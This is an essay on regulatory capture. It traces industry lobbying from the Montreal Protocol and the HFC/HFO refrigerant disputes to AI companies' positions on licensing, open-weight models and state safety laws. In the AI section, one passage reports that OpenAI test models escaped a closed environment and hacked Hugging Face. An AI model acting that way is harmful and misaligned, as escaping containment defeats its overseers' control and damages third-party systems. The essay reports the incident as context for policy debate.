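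The increase remained when Dugoua gave more weight to frequently cited documents or to those that mentioned a molecule many times, and when she allowed for earlier patents leading to later ones. In a placebo test, she applied the synthetic control to each pollutant as if the treaty had covered it, and few showed a comparable rise.

Dugoua also considered whether companies had developed the substitutes in secret and patented them only when the treaty created a market. European producers suspected DuPont of doing this. If companies had done so, patents should have jumped within months of September 1987, as each hurried to file before its rivals. Instead the monthly counts rose gradually, and the effect became statistically significant only in 1989. However, within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied did file some patents that other inventors later cited heavily, so both probably had a head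 start on parts of the technology. Of the 566 companies that patented on the substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before. These newcomers filed 43 percent of the patents, which is hard to explain by secrecy at the big producers.

The study is weaker on what caused the increase. Dugoua acknowledges that her estimate combines the effects of the treaty, its ratifications, the amendments of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that implemented them. The Ozone Trends Panel's report and DuPont's promise to leave the business, both from March 1988, also fall within the period and concern the same molecules, so no comparison with air pollutants can remove their influence. Frieherr, in *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*, a magazine article of the time, attributes the sudden race for substitutes to both the treaty and a decision by DuPont. Dugoua did rule out consumer pressure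 as the main cause by examining six substitutes with only industrial uses. Patents also rose sharply for most of them.

Her choice of molecules may exaggerate the effect. Twelve of the 14 come from a December 1988 report, more than a year after the signing, by which time producers had already decided which compounds to pursue. A list from 1986 might have included more failures. On the other hand, the study misses research on other kinds of replacement. Andersen and colleagues estimate that only 15 percent of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances switched to HFCs and similar fluorinated chemicals. In the rest, users changed technology, prevented leaks or did without.

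### Cheap treaties and the ratchet

A well-known theory implies that the treaty should have made little difference. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett modelled countries that each pay for their own pollution cuts while all share the benefits. Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each unit of pollution that one of them cuts is worth 1 to every country. If cutting a unit costs 0.9, each country gains by doing it whatever the others do. If it costs 5, the cut is worth 10 to the ten countries together, but the country that pays for it loses 4 and would rather another country did it. Barrett found that large agreements hold without outside enforcement only when cuts are cheap, and that countries would then make most of those cuts even without an agreement.

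On this view, governments signed in 1987 because cutting CFCs was cheap. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler made a similar argument in 1997. A 1987 EPA analysis supports it, having found that the benefits, mostly cancers avoided, far exceeded industry's costs. Some of the cuts were cheap. Companies could recycle CFCs, stop leaks and, in Europe, change the propellant in spray cans. Beyond these measures, the costs rose steeply and became hard to predict.

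Dugoua accepts much of this but adds that costs can fall once cutting begins. Governments first agree on a modest but binding limit that looks affordable. Companies do research to meet it, the research lowers the cost of further cuts, and governments can then agree on a tighter limit. In the ten-country example, suppose that half the cuts cost 0.9 per unit and the other half cost 5. The countries agree only on the cheaper half. If research then lowers the cost of the other half to 0.9, they can agree on all the cuts.

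The treaty's history fits this pattern. Governments promised in 1987 to halve CFC output, agreed in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 moved the date to 1996. By 1991 the treaty's technical advisers expected consumption to fall to half its 1986 level in 1992, three years ahead of the schedule set in 1990.

Companies could have met much of the 1987 target with recycling and hydrocarbon sprays, so the target alone gave them limited reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on new refrigerants. They must have expected demand to keep growing against the cap, or the cap to tighten, and probably both. DuPont called for a complete phase-out six months after the signing. If everyone had believed that a modest limit was permanent, companies might have recycled a good deal and developed very few new chemicals.

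The limit also had to be binding. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a company had no reason to expect to lose customers to producers there. Barrett later suggested that these trade measures solved the enforcement problem. His theory and Dugoua's findings therefore differ mainly on what "low cost" means, because Dugoua's governments needed only to expect low costs. That makes her version harder to refute, since someone could claim that the members of almost any signed treaty expected low costs.

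### Who decided what was feasible

Falkner reverses part of this sequence. He argues that companies had "technological power", the power to direct innovation and its introduction into the market, and that their technical choices shaped the rules as much as the rules shaped their research. Governments had little independent knowledge of what industry could achieve. In 1989 a United Nations technology panel that included industry experts reported that countries could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. DuPont and Hoechst had already committed to leaving the CFC business, and governments agreed on a full phase-out the next year.

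His best evidence is the difference between industries under the same treaty. Electronics companies had insisted they needed CFC-113, a cleaning solvent, and chemical producers had warned it would be the hardest of the main CFCs to replace. In 1988 AT&T and a small company called Petroferm announced that a solvent derived from natural products could clean circuit boards. Other companies changed their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

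In refrigeration and air conditioning, use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Equipment makers, who had close ties with the chemical producers, waited for them to supply a new fluid and rejected hydrocarbon refrigerants, which already worked. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 the technology had 90 percent of the German household market. American safety regulations kept it out of the United States. Evidently, a working substitute can go unsold for years if the industry's usual suppliers have something else to offer.

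Falkner's account explains why one industry moved so much faster than another, which the treaty cannot. But he goes too far when he says that corporate decisions did more than any political or scientific development to change what negotiators thought possible. Electronics companies had defended CFC-113 until the treaty threatened their supply. Governments also did some of the research. NIST, the American government's standards laboratory, responded to the treaty's timetable by measuring the properties of possible refrigerants and giving companies the results in a computer program.

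Companies could also use their technical influence to slow the tightening of restrictions. DuPont and Atochem had invested in HCFCs, substitutes that still deplete ozone, and wanted years of sales in return. In 1992, after lobbying by American industry, the United States won permission for some large air conditioners to use HCFCs until 2030. Three years later the treaty's technical advisers judged that ending HCFC use by 2015 was feasible but would cost too much, because the equipment would last well beyond that date. The owners of the new equipment, like the makers of HCFCs, now stood to lose from further restrictions.

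### Methyl bromide

Substitutes were harder to find in farming. Growers of strawberries, tomatoes and other crops injected methyl bromide, a toxic gas, into the soil before planting. It killed fungi, worms and weeds in one treatment, whereas most alternatives controlled only some of these pests or worked only in certain soils. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992, and in 1997 the developed countries agreed to stop using it by 2005, except for exempted uses.

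A country could ask for a "critical use" exemption where growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative. Because the test was also economic, a substitute that worked but reduced a farm's income could count as unavailable. For 2005, when use was supposed to end, the treaty's members allowed the United States about 9,500 tonnes, or 37 percent of its 1991 consumption. The allowance then shrank almost every year. In 2016, the last year of the American exemptions, it was about 235 tonnes, nearly all for strawberries in California. A separate exemption for fumigating traded goods against pests has no end date, and countries still use thousands of tonnes a year under it.

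The ratchet did work here, but American growers needed 12 years beyond the deadline, even though they had known since 1992 that limits were coming. Refrigerator makers could switch to one new fluid and add a few dollars to the price, but growers had to find a different combination of treatments for each crop and soil, and could lose part of a harvest if they chose poorly. Growers who expected an exemption to give them another year's supply probably also had less reason to experiment.

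## Producers who gain when rivals are restricted: from HFCs to HFOs

HFC-134a, which replaced CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners, does not harm the ozone layer but warms the climate, and by the 2010s governments wanted to restrict it as well. Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015, went to court to defend an American limit on HFCs. Both sold HFCs, but they also sold the patented chemical most likely to replace HFC-134a. Arkema of France and Mexichem of Mexico, which made HFC-134a but not its successor, sued to overturn the limit.

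### How a costly rule can raise profits

A firm can profit from a rule that makes its own product more expensive to produce. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, consider a large producer that competes with a group of small ones. If a rule raises the small producers' costs, they supply less and the market price goes up. The large producer gains, even if it sells no more than before, when

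rise in price > rise in its own average cost

The price rises less when customers can easily do without the product. Salop and Scheffman's algebra gives, for small changes,

rise in price = rise in rivals' marginal cost ÷ (1 + e ÷ ((1 − s) × r))

where marginal cost is the cost of making one more unit, s is the large firm's market share, e is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1 percent, and r is the percentage by which the same price rise would increase the rivals' output.

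Suppose two firms, A and B, each sell 10 million kilograms of refrigerant a year at $10 a kilogram. Each has an average cost of $8 a kilogram and earns $20 million. A new rule requires a different chemical. A has already developed one, so the rule raises its cost by only $1 a kilogram, compared with $2.80 for B. Let s be 0.5, r be 1 and e be 0.2. The divisor is then 1 + 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and the price rises by $2. A now earns $3 a kilogram, or $30 million on the same sales. B earns only about $1.20 a kilogram and sells less. A should support this rule even if nobody threatens it or offers it a side payment.

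If customers had good alternatives and e were 2, the divisor would be 5 and the price would rise by only 56 cents. Firm A would lose money under the same rule and should oppose it. Refrigerant is a tiny part of a refrigerator's price, so overall demand for refrigerants is probably insensitive to price, but a cheap alternative from outside the industry would make it more sensitive. A producer in A's position should therefore want governments to restrict both the old chemical and cheap alternatives.

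Salop and Scheffman compare raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. Raising rivals' costs requires no initial loss and works even if the rivals stay in business. A compulsory product standard may exclude them at almost no cost to the firm that benefits. Consumers usually pay more as a result. However, their measure of welfare covers only consumers and producers, not anyone else the product harms, so it cannot be used to determine whether an environmental rule is worth having.

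The economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983, focuses more on how such rules become law. While reviewing proposed regulations for the US government, Yandle was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in removing costly ones. His example is the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support it on moral grounds, and bootleggers support it because it shuts down their competitors. The Baptists' cause gives politicians a public reason to pass a law that also moves money to the bootleggers.

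Salop and Scheffman's condition predicts that firms will support a rule when they can comply with it more cheaply than their competitors. Yandle's theory predicts that governments will adopt, and find hard to repeal, rules that address a widespread public concern while benefiting an organised group. The hazard may be real under either theory, just as the Baptists may be right about alcohol.

### A new refrigerant and its patents

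HFC-134a has a global warming potential of about 1,300, meaning that a kilogram of it warms the climate about 1,300 times as much over a century as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. In 2006 the European Union adopted a global warming potential limit of 150 for refrigerants in car air conditioners, and by 2017 the limit applied to every new car.

DuPont and Honeywell jointly developed HFO-1234yf, which has a global warming potential below 1 and, in a system designed for it, cools about as efficiently as HFC-134a. In August 2017, Chemours was the largest seller and Honeywell its only competitor, according to Willams's *Industry and Environmentalists Slam HFC Ruling* (2017).

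Patents helped keep the number of sellers small. *Status of Patents and Legal Challenges* (Taddonio, Sun and colleagues, 2021) identified seven American patents on using HFO-1234yf in cars, all held by Honeywell. Because these patents covered the chemical's use, a competitor that invented its own way of making it would still have needed a licence to sell it to carmakers.

Arkema had its own production process and planned a plant in China, but Honeywell sued it for patent infringement in Germany in 2009. In 2011 Arkema complained to the European Commission that Honeywell was abusing its dominant position by refusing to license the patents. The Commission told Honeywell and DuPont in October 2014 that they might have unfairly limited supplies. CHEManager's *Arkema Complains Again to EU about Honeywell* (2017) reports that the inquiry appeared to have stalled by June 2017, when Arkema replaced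 its complaint with a new one. Honeywell called the new complaint "without merit".

The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, an American policy group, argued that patents would not stop other companies or countries from adopting the new chemicals. According to Cooling Post's *Patents no barrier to HFC phase-down*, the group counted 1,428 American patent filings on HFO-1234yf, of which the patent office had granted only 477. It expected many of the others to fail or lapse, and many of those in force to expire in the 2020s. The Montreal Protocol's fund could also help developing countries with royalties.

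The group was largely right about how the patents would end. By 2022 Europe had revoked seven of the eight patents that Taddonio and colleagues found on using the chemical in cars, and the remaining European and American ones had at most about two years left. But the number of revoked patents is a poor measure of the harm, because one valid patent can keep a competitor out.

A doubtful patent can also discourage competitors for years while its validity is in dispute. Honeywell applied for one of its main American patents in 2003. An appeal board upheld the rejection of all its claims in 2016, a court sent the case back in 2017, and the board rejected the claims again in 2020. Honeywell's next appeal was still pending in August 2021, little more than two years before the patent was due to expire.

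In China, patents on using the chemical in cars run until as late as 2030, and most new cars there still used HFC-134a when Taddonio and colleagues wrote. HFC-134a is cheaper, so the patents may not be the main reason carmakers kept using it. The patents probably did real but temporary harm by giving two companies roughly a decade with little competition.

### The lawsuit over HFC-134a

*Mexichem Fluor, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017) recounts that the EPA approved HFCs in 1994 as safe substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2015 the agency banned certain HFCs from many spray cans, car air conditioners, commercial refrigerators and foams. It relied on a section of the Clean Air Act that requires manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting substances with safe alternatives.

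Arkema and Mexichem argued that manufacturers who had switched to HFCs had already replaced ozone-depleting substances, so the EPA could not order them to switch again. Both of Yandle's kinds of supporter joined the case on the EPA's side: the producers Honeywell and Chemours, and the NRDC, an environmental group. The NRDC, whose lawsuit had worried CFC producers in the 1980s, had also petitioned for the HFC limits, as described in its *HFC Phasedown Is Good for the Climate & Good for Business*.

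They lost by two votes to one on 8 August 2017. In the majority opinion, Brett Kavanaugh argued that a chemical, like a president, is replaced only once. He wrote that Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush at noon on 20 January 2009, and did not replace him again each time he walked into the Oval Office.

Two days later Adamczyk (2017), Honeywell's chief executive, and his counterpart at Chemours, Mark Vergnano, asked the head of the EPA for a meeting. They wrote that American companies had invested well over $1 billion in HFOs and that "foreign competitors" which had not invested were using American courts to hurt them. They stressed jobs, factories and exports, and did not mention the climate. Their choice of arguments is only weak evidence of their motives, because the Trump administration was hostile to climate policy and any competent lobbyist would have done the same. But Durwood Zaelke,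 an environmental advocate who wanted HFCs restricted, also told Willams that the case was really a trade dispute.

Honeywell and Chemours asked the Supreme Court to restore the rule in 2018, and it refused.

### All four companies support a treaty

In October 2016, while the lawsuit was under way, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. The Kigali Amendment requires developed countries to cut their HFC consumption by 85 percent by 2036. The United States could join only with the Senate's consent.

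Cooling Post's *US industry urges Trump to back Kigali* reports that 32 companies, including Honeywell, Chemours and Arkema, asked Trump on 18 May 2018 to send the Kigali Amendment to the Senate. *US Industries Ask Trump Admin To Endorse Global Hydrofluorocarbon Deal* (Hogue, 2018) also lists Mexichem among the companies lobbying for the amendment, although these companies disagreed about how the United States should carry it out.

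In their letter, the companies warned that staying out of the amendment could hand the American competitive advantage to others such as China (Garry, 2018, in *HVAC&R firms urge Trump to refer Kigali Amendment to Senate*). Dave Banks, a business lobbyist, told the reporter Eric Wolff that the deal was a trade initiative that would "help shut out the Chinese" and also benefit the climate.

It is less obvious why Arkema and Mexichem supported the amendment after winning their case against the EPA's rule. Both companies declined to comment on the lawsuit for the Axios article *Industry to Trump*. Arkema's views may have changed less than they seem to have, because the company already belonged to a trade group that supported the amendment in 2017. It may have objected to the EPA's rule without objecting to a gradual reduction in HFCs.

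An HFC producer could reasonably fight a ban and support a quota, because the two restrictions affected it differently. The EPA's rule banned HFC-134a from particular uses, so a company without a replacement lost those customers. The amendment reduces the total quantity of HFCs in steps, and a country can let producers share what remains. As the supply shrinks, the price can rise. Salop and Scheffman note that when entry barriers protect an industry, a rule that raises everyone's costs can increase the industry's total profit.

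The slower timetable also suited Arkema because it wanted to sell HFO-1234yf itself. The deep cuts in HFCs would come after 2023, when most of Honeywell's American patents on using the chemical in cars would expire. Honeywell and Chemours would still have a head start, but Arkema could expect to share in the market that the cuts created.

Other rules were likely even without the EPA's. Francis Dietz of the air-conditioning manufacturers' association told Axios that its members wanted one global process "rather than having a patchwork of regulations". The difference between a ban and a quota seems the strongest of these explanations for both companies, since it applies even to a producer with no plans to make HFOs.

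### The law of 2020 and the delay of 2026

Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020. The act gave the EPA the clear authority over HFCs that the court had said it lacked, and required the same 85 percent reduction as the Kigali Amendment. The EPA then allocated most of the permits to produce and import HFCs based on firms' past business, which favoured established producers. The Senate approved the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, and the United States ratified it that autumn.

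The AIM Act had unusual support from both parties, partly because factories making alternatives to HFCs were spread across the country, as Chemnick explains in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (2026). By then many manufacturers besides Honeywell and Chemours had invested in the move away from HFCs. Hillphoenix, which makes supermarket refrigerators that use carbon dioxide, tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for the EPA's deadlines.

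In May 2026 the Trump administration gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years before they have to stop buying new HFC equipment. The EPA estimated that the delay would save $976 million by 2050, but did not estimate how much manufacturers that had prepared for the old dates would lose. John Hurst, who leads the trade group to which Arkema, Honeywell and Chemours had belonged in 2018, told Chemnick that the agency was "rewarding the companies that did not invest". Solstice Advanced Materials, Honeywell's former HFO business, had proposed shorter extensions.

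Several trade groups challenged the delay in court in June (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*). Environmental groups had also sued by the time California did in July (Chemnick, 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*). Alta Refrigeration, a manufacturer in Georgia, sued too, but because it thinks the EPA should have relaxed the rules further (McKenna, 2026, *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer*).

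The dispute fits both theories fairly well. A company that has paid for new factories loses its advantage when the government lets competitors keep selling old equipment, so it should oppose the delay. Yandle would also expect the alliance to defend its rule. The alliance could not prevent the delay, but the AIM Act survives, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to the EPA's powers under it (Kurt, 2026, in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear Refrigerant Case Seeking to Curb EPA Power*).

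### When the restriction reaches HFOs

In January 2023, authorities from five European countries proposed restricting PFAS, a large family of fluorinated compounds called "forever chemicals" because they or their breakdown products persist so long in the environment. HFO-1234yf falls within the proposal's definition. It lasts only 5 to 15 days in the air but turns almost entirely into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which persists in water and is very hard to remove.

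The proposal is a useful test of motive because Honeywell and Chemours were both selling HFO-1234yf when the five countries submitted it. In *Exclusion or Derogation of HFO-1234yf in MAC/TMS Applications from the PFAS Proposal* (2023), a submission to the European Chemicals Agency, Honeywell asked for the chemical's use in vehicles to be excluded completely from the proposal, or else exempted until at least 2055. It offered tighter limits on leaks and better recovery of old refrigerant in place of the restriction.

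In September 2026 Chemours supported carmakers who wanted at least 13 more years for HFO-1234yf in light electric vehicles and 20 for other vehicles. Climate Control News' *Chemours calls for F-Gas extension* (2026) quotes a Chemours executive as saying that the last change, from HFC-134a to HFO-1234yf, had taken more than 15 years even though the new chemical was nearly a drop-in replacement. Chemours and Honeywell had stressed the cost of delay to companies invested in HFO-1234yf when HFC-134a was the target, but now stressed how long carmakers would need to replace HFO-1234yf.

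The companies' change of emphasis suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one, because a company could sincerely want limits on HFCs and consider limits on HFOs unjustified. HFCs undoubtedly warm the climate, whereas the United Nations panels that Honeywell cites expect little harm from TFA at current and projected levels. However, The Intercept's *How a DuPont Spinoff Lobbied the EPA* (2018) describes a Norwegian government report that recommended phasing out HFOs because of TFA, and a study in Beijing that found a 17-fold increase in TFA in water over ten years.

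Chemours's attitude to natural refrigerants is a cleaner test, because the hazard is global warming, which also justified restricting HFCs. Propane, ammonia and carbon dioxide have global warming potentials between zero and four, and nobody holds a patent on them as substances. HFO-1234yf has a similarly low potential, but Chemours also sells blends of HFOs and HFCs, including two with potentials of 573 and 1,282. In May 2017 Chemours complained to the EPA about competition from natural refrigerants and asked it to "protect significant new U.S. investments".

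Chemours argued that natural refrigerants performed poorly and were dangerous. The Intercept calls this largely incorrect, but the objection has some merit for cars. Honeywell cites a Chinese study in which systems using carbon dioxide or flammable gases needed roughly 20 percent more power over a year than those using HFO-1234yf. Generating the extra power can warm the climate. But a company chiefly concerned about warming would have had little reason to ask for protection against natural refrigerants in supermarkets, where they already worked well. Salop and Scheffman's condition predicts this request, because cheap alternatives limit what a producer can charge for its new chemical.

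European governments have not yet decided on PFAS restrictions. A committee of the chemicals agency adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026 (Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*, 2026). The opinion supported restrictions, and legislation is likely to follow in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026).

### Signs of a firm's motive

A company's support for a restriction is weak evidence of its motive, because a company that wants safety and one that wants an advantage would both lobby for the restriction and oppose its repeal. The two motives lead to different behaviour in other situations.

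| Situation | Safety is the main motive | Advantage is the main motive | What happened with HFOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule reaches the firm's own product | Applies the same standard of evidence | Asks for exemptions | Honeywell asked for exclusion, and Chemours for a long delay |
| Someone else sells an equally safe product | Welcomes it | Asks for protection | Chemours sought help against natural refrigerants |
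| Competitors need its patents to comply | Licenses them widely | Refuses or sues | Honeywell sued Arkema, which accused it of refusing a licence |

None of these signs is conclusive. Cooling Post reports that Daikin, a Japanese air conditioner manufacturer, offered free access to its patents on using another refrigerant, HFC-32. Daikin may have made this seemingly generous offer to enlarge the market for equipment that uses HFC-32. A firm's requests for exemptions may be justified if replacing its product would be slow or dangerous. The signs are more persuasive together, and for Honeywell and Chemours they point mainly to advantage.

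The restriction can still be a good one, because it reduces warming by the same amount whatever Honeywell's reasons were. Half a kilogram of HFC-134a leaking from a car warms the climate as much as 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide, while the same amount of HFO-1234yf warms it less than half a kilogram of carbon dioxide would. Governments can also reduce Honeywell's commercial advantage without losing the climate benefit. Europe's limit for car air conditioners, for example, allows any refrigerant with a global warming potential below 150, so carmakers can choose carbon dioxide and pay nothing for Honeywell's patents.

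## AI developers' support for licensing and for limits on open models

Leading AI companies have asked governments to regulate them since 2023. Critics suspect that they want an advantage over competitors, the motive that best fits Honeywell and Chemours. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. He added that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, backed licensing later that month and proposed extending it to the data centres that run the most capable models.

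Congress never created the agency. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from releasing an advanced model until it met safety criteria, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Congress has not passed that bill either.

### Approval without a licensing law

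A presidential order of 2 June 2026 stated that it authorised no mandatory licensing of new models, but the Trump administration soon began to control some releases. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a general release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, but it had not published the framework by mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders cannot tell about it.

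This informal licensing has so far affected only three models, and the government lifted the controls on Anthropic's two by early July, after the company added safeguards. All three models belonged to leading companies, so it has restrained the firms that critics expected a licence to protect. It could still distort competition by favouring the companies with the best political connections, whatever their size. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested.

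That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger system with mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. He wrote that the release of models that fail should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

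### How a licence could protect the leaders

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. By this definition, a rule that large companies want is not capture if it serves the public. People who expect AI licensing to lead to capture make claims about compliance costs, prices and the terms of the licence.

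Many compliance costs are fixed. If safety staff, secure computers and outside evaluators cost every company $50 million a year, that would be 0.5 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million. OpenAI made this argument in a 2025 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

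Open-weight models put downward pressure on prices. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter the models, and any company with suitable computers can sell access to them. Competition among these sellers pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves the developer of a closed model less room to recover what it spent on training. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that most open models compete "on cost, control, and latency" and not at the frontier. A closed developer that seeks an advantage from a rule should therefore want it to cover open models too, just as a refrigerant producer would want limits on cheap alternatives.

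Whether a licence would exclude open-weight models depends on its terms. Amodei objects that developers can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse once they release such a model. If a licence required those abilities, no open-weight model could qualify, however harmless. If it required only that a model pass tests for dangerous abilities, weaker open models could qualify, but the strongest might not. In a 2024 newspaper article, investors at the venture capital firm a16z predicted that the requirements would start to apply just as an open model became a competitive threat. They took this as proof of bad intent, but a rule based on dangerous capabilities would have the same effect, since a more capable model is usually both more dangerous and more competitive.

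### Compute costs and revenue thresholds

One common reply to the capture argument is that a licence would make little difference, because the cost of computing power already keeps new companies out. An economist whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 said that the worry about regulatory barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". This reply is persuasive for companies that want to build the most capable model, but much less so for those that want to sell a slightly worse one at a much lower price, and the capture argument is mostly about the second group.

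Another reply is that the rules exempt small firms, and the state laws largely bear this out.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who carries the main duties | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | None in this law |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | None |
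| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit of compliance, from 2028 |
| Massachusetts, Senate text | Under negotiation | Large frontier developers | Yearly audit, plus a risk evaluation at least every 120 days |

None of these is a licence, because none lets the state refuse permission to release a model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three enacted laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Even these duties don't apply to most start-ups, since SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. But a developer that trains a model that large must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and report serious safety incidents, even if it earns less than $500 million. SB 53 makes no exception for open weights.

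A narrower version of the capture argument still holds. With the hypothetical $50 million compliance cost, a company just above the threshold would spend 10 percent of its revenue on compliance, compared with 0.5 percent for the $10 billion company. Mid-sized challengers would bear the heaviest burden relative to revenue, and they are more likely than start-ups to take customers from the leaders. The disclosures that SB 53 requires surely cost much less than $50 million, so for now the concern is mainly about requirements that legislators might add.

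In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. A month earlier, models that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the law had not required anyone to report it. Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor models for this kind of conduct during training and evaluation, and strengthen security throughout development.

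Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established firms, although he thought the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI had already started paying for similar safeguards, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that made its competitors pay for them too would remove that disadvantage, as Salop and Scheffman's condition would predict. But OpenAI also had a defensive reason to speak up, because after the hack it had to expect stricter rules and could hope to influence how they defined an incident. Its own definition was narrow and closely matched what its models had just done.

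### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anthropic's warning about open-weight models is about their safety after release, while OpenAI's is about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes Anthropic's position roughly correctly but overstates OpenAI's. OpenAI has published an open-weight model of its own, and Lehane writes that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

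American officials have taken up the distillation charge against Chinese developers. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, although Axios notes that the United States did not yet have detailed safety standards for its own models. If the charge is true, Chinese companies used American models to build comparable systems cheaply, then sold subsidised versions in Western markets.

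If a competitor can reproduce much of a leading model's ability by training on its outputs, a practice called distillation, the high cost of training does not protect the leader for long. The leader then has a stronger commercial reason to want the copies restricted. Complaints about distillation are mostly about unfair competition. A copied model is no more dangerous than an equally capable one built independently, though copying may put dangerous abilities into more hands sooner. Advocates of open models fear that a rule against distillation would in practice restrict models whose developers copied nothing.

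David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argues that stricter scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to all the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". Researchers can modify and study open-weight models in ways that closed models do not allow.

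Investors have been blunter. In a 2024 article, a16z wrote that the true purpose of AI regulation was "to suppress open-source innovation and deter competitive startups". It compared the large AI companies to Microsoft, whose executives had attacked the free Linux operating system as insecure when it threatened their own. The firm also cited studies from Stanford and the research institute RAND that found open models no riskier than closed ones. Those studies predate models capable of the hacking that led the government to restrict Mythos, so they cannot settle whether open models are riskier now. The accusers are also beneficiaries, since a16z makes its money from start-ups and many start-ups build their products on open models. Wei and colleagues list the firm's statements among the accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests.

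Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has been downloaded, and Amodei is right about this whatever his motives. The right policy response depends on how dangerous the model is. The regulatory capture argument is strongest when a company wants limits on open models that would pass the same safety tests as its own.

### Two versions of a Massachusetts law

The leading companies disagree on how strictly a state should regulate them. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts proposal that, according to Axios, would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports of the findings, and would let the attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. A few weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

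In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed *Senate No. 3224* (2026), which calls for more frequent reviews. A large developer would pay for a yearly audit of whether it had followed the law, much as in Illinois. It would also hire independent evaluators at least every 120 days to judge how dangerous its models were. The evaluators would get access to its most capable models, say whether they disagreed with its published risk report, and make their findings public within 30 days of delivering them to the company. The state could not use the findings to stop development (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*), so a company would mainly risk delay and embarrassment.

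OpenAI told Ryan that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks in question. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. The comparison is partly fair, since an audit of paperwork cannot reveal whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI had already argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. Google also opposed the Senate's proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

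Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" and paid for a poll on the subject. The MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reports broad support among 1,264 registered voters. A company's own poll is weak evidence of what voters want, but paying for one suggests that Anthropic was trying to get the proposal passed, not just endorsing it.

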